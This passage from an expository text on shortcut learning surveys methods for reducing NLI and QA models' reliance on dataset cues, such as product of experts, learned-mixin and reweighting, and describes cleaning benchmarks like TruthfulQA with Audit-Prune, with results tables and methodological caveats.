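If g(x) is 0, the bias model has no influence. Models sometimes set g(x) close to 0 for nearly every example, which cancels the repair, so another version adds a penalty to prevent this.

#### Real cues

On HANS, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, and reweighting raised it to 69.2%. Both methods lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about a point. Clark and colleagues also tried to make BiDAF less vulnerable to the AddSent distractors in SQuAD. Their first bias model selected the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question. A second bias model ignored pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never repeat those from the question.

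| Training method | Bias model | F1, AddSent | F1, ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Product | All words | 44.4 | 78.2 |
| Product | Without pronouns and numbers | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | All words | 48.3 | 74.1 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | Without pronouns and numbers | 51.8 | 75.9 |

The closer the bias model was to the suspected shortcut, the more the score improved. This supports Jia and Liang's view that the models matched words between question and passage. But the researchers used their knowledge of how Jia and Liang built the distractors, and they chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, which they call an important caveat. For the last two rows, they therefore partly assumed the diagnosis that the results appear to confirm.

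A fairer test is whether a bias model for the suspected cue works better than one for a different cue. He et al., who developed the product method independently, compared a hypothesis-only bias model with one that used word overlap and other handcrafted features. The table shows F1 on the non-entailed pairs in HANS.

| Main model | Bias model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
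| BERT | none | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| BERT | Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| BERT | Overlap features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| ESIM | none | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| ESIM | Hypothesis only | 10.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| ESIM | Overlap features | 19.6 | 39.4 | 48.3 |

The overlap features worked better in five of the six comparisons, as expected if the diagnosis is right. The exception is the largest gain in the table, where a hypothesis-only model improved BERT's score on lexical overlap pairs by 72 points even though it never receives the premise and so cannot detect overlap. Reducing the influence of easy examples in general may have been enough to produce this gain, and scores on these pairs vary widely between training runs. An improvement on HANS is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked by removing the cue it targeted.

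The choice of bias model also determines how much useful information the main model loses. When He and colleagues used the classifier that ignores word order as the bias model, ESIM's accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.0% to 62.3%. That classifier gets 81.2% of SNLI right, so ESIM could learn little from most of the training examples. Many of those examples probably depend on legitimate knowledge, for example that dogs are animals.

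#### Removing information from the representation

In 2019, Belinkov and co-authors proposed a different repair that changes a model's internal representation of the hypothesis. A second classifier learns to predict the label from that representation, while the main model learns to make this prediction fail. This should force the main model to use the premise. He, Zha and Wang object that cues are hard to separate from meaning. If the representation no longer contains "not", for example, the model loses a word it needs. They argue that only the link between the word and the label is at fault, so a repair should change how the model learns this link and leave the word in place.

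### Bias models without a named cue

All these bias models except AFLite's classifiers require someone to suspect a particular cue or part of the input. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, avoid this by using the early stages of training. When they planted a cue in MultiNLI, BERT learned it long before it learned the task. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every test item where the cue was correct and wrong on almost every item where it wasn't.

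Their bias model is therefore another BERT, trained for three passes over only 2,000 MultiNLI examples. They trained it ten times to see whether it reliably learned cues. One run failed to learn anything. The other nine scored 79% to 85% on items that a simple overlap model got right and 56% to 59% on the rest. The gap was similar for hypothesis-only cues, so the model had apparently learned both overlap and hypothesis-only cues.

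Used with the product of experts, this bias model raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, compared with 67.9% for a bias model that targeted overlap. But accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%. Utama and colleagues reduced this drop by gradually returning to ordinary training, though returning too far made the model use the shortcuts again.

They also tested models trained on MultiNLI on four other NLI datasets, this time with a related method that makes the model less confident on examples with cues. Targeting overlap raised accuracy by more than a point on two datasets but lowered it by about half a point on the other two, so a repair aimed at one known cue can reduce accuracy elsewhere. The general bias model brought small gains on all four, 1.1 points on average, but these gains are weaker evidence about the cause of the errors, since a bias model trained on 2,000 examples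 may learn several cues and some of the real task.

### How much repairs help on other datasets

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, compared five repairs under the same conditions. They trained a simple neural network on SNLI and averaged its accuracy over 14 other NLI test sets, which are less likely to share SNLI's cues.

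| Training method | SNLI | Average of 14 other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 49.4% |
| Removing hypothesis information | 78.4% | 50.5% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Learned-mixin | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 49.9% |

Schlegel and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of up to 7%, but that figure is relative to the starting score. The actual gain is 3.3 points, less than half of the 8.3 points that the product of experts lost on SNLI. Always giving the most frequent label would score 47.1% on average, and the best repair was only 5.6 points better. BERT reached 62.2% with ordinary training. SNLI's cues were therefore only part of the reason the simple network did so badly elsewhere, and pretraining on a lot of text helped more than any repair.

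These repairs need NLI training examples, so they do not apply directly to a language model that answers from a prompt. A researcher can still change the input, as McKenna and colleagues did when they replaced names with placeholders. This supported their diagnosis without retraining, but it did not repair the model.

### Repairing the tests themselves

A repaired model still takes the same flawed test, and a current language model may never have trained on the benchmark at all. Recent work therefore also cleans the tests. Namjoo and colleagues, whose simple classifier could often pick the true answer in TruthfulQA from surface features such as negation, hedging and length, developed a method called Audit-Prune. It works on tests that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one:

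1. Train the classifier on the surface features of the answers, without the questions.
2. Find the pair that most strengthens the overall pattern, for example one whose correct answer has far more negations than the incorrect one, if correct answers have more negations in general.
3. Delete this pair, retrain the classifier, and repeat until its performance is close to chance.
4. Restore deleted pairs wherever this doesn't bring the pattern back.

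The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Deleting 314 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs reduced the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. AFLite, set to keep the same number of pairs, left it at 0.603, which is unsurprising because it doesn't target these six features. The ranking of 14 language models on the cleaned test correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full test, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

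Namjoo and colleagues also used the cleaned pairs as training data, which tests the diagnosis. They trained classifiers to recognise true answers from the internal representations of nine language models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the surface cues pointed to the false answer, and on 131 pairs with naturally written answers. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Representations from | Reversed cues: full data | Reversed cues: random 476 pairs | Reversed cues: cleaned data | Natural: full data | Natural: cleaned data |
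|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| ModernBERT | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |

Eight of the nine classifiers did better on the pairs with reversed cues after training on the cleaned data, five of them significantly. None of the nine changed significantly on the natural pairs. A correct diagnosis predicts roughly this pattern, and the random subsets show that the smaller amount of data was not responsible. However, the researchers used the same six features to clean the data and to design the reversed pairs, so the experiment does not show that the classifiers stopped using other cues.

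Cleaning can also delete valid content, since the right answer to a question about a misconception often contains a negation. The researchers mention this risk and do not claim that the cleaned version is free of cues.

They also applied the six features to other benchmarks. In HaluEval QA, where the task is to recognise made-up answers, the AUC was 0.973, mainly because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The AUC was 0.641 for MultiNLI, 0.591 for SNLI and 0.525 for BoolQ. Since hypothesis-only classifiers do well on SNLI, its modest AUC shows that a short list of features can miss a lot.

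Another way to clean a test is to delete questions that language models can answer from the options alone. Namjoo and colleagues point out that on questions about truth, this mostly removes items whose facts the models know, and that the result may not hold for stronger models. Even when prompted models do badly without the question, a trained classifier may still find cues in the test, as is the case with GoldenSwag.
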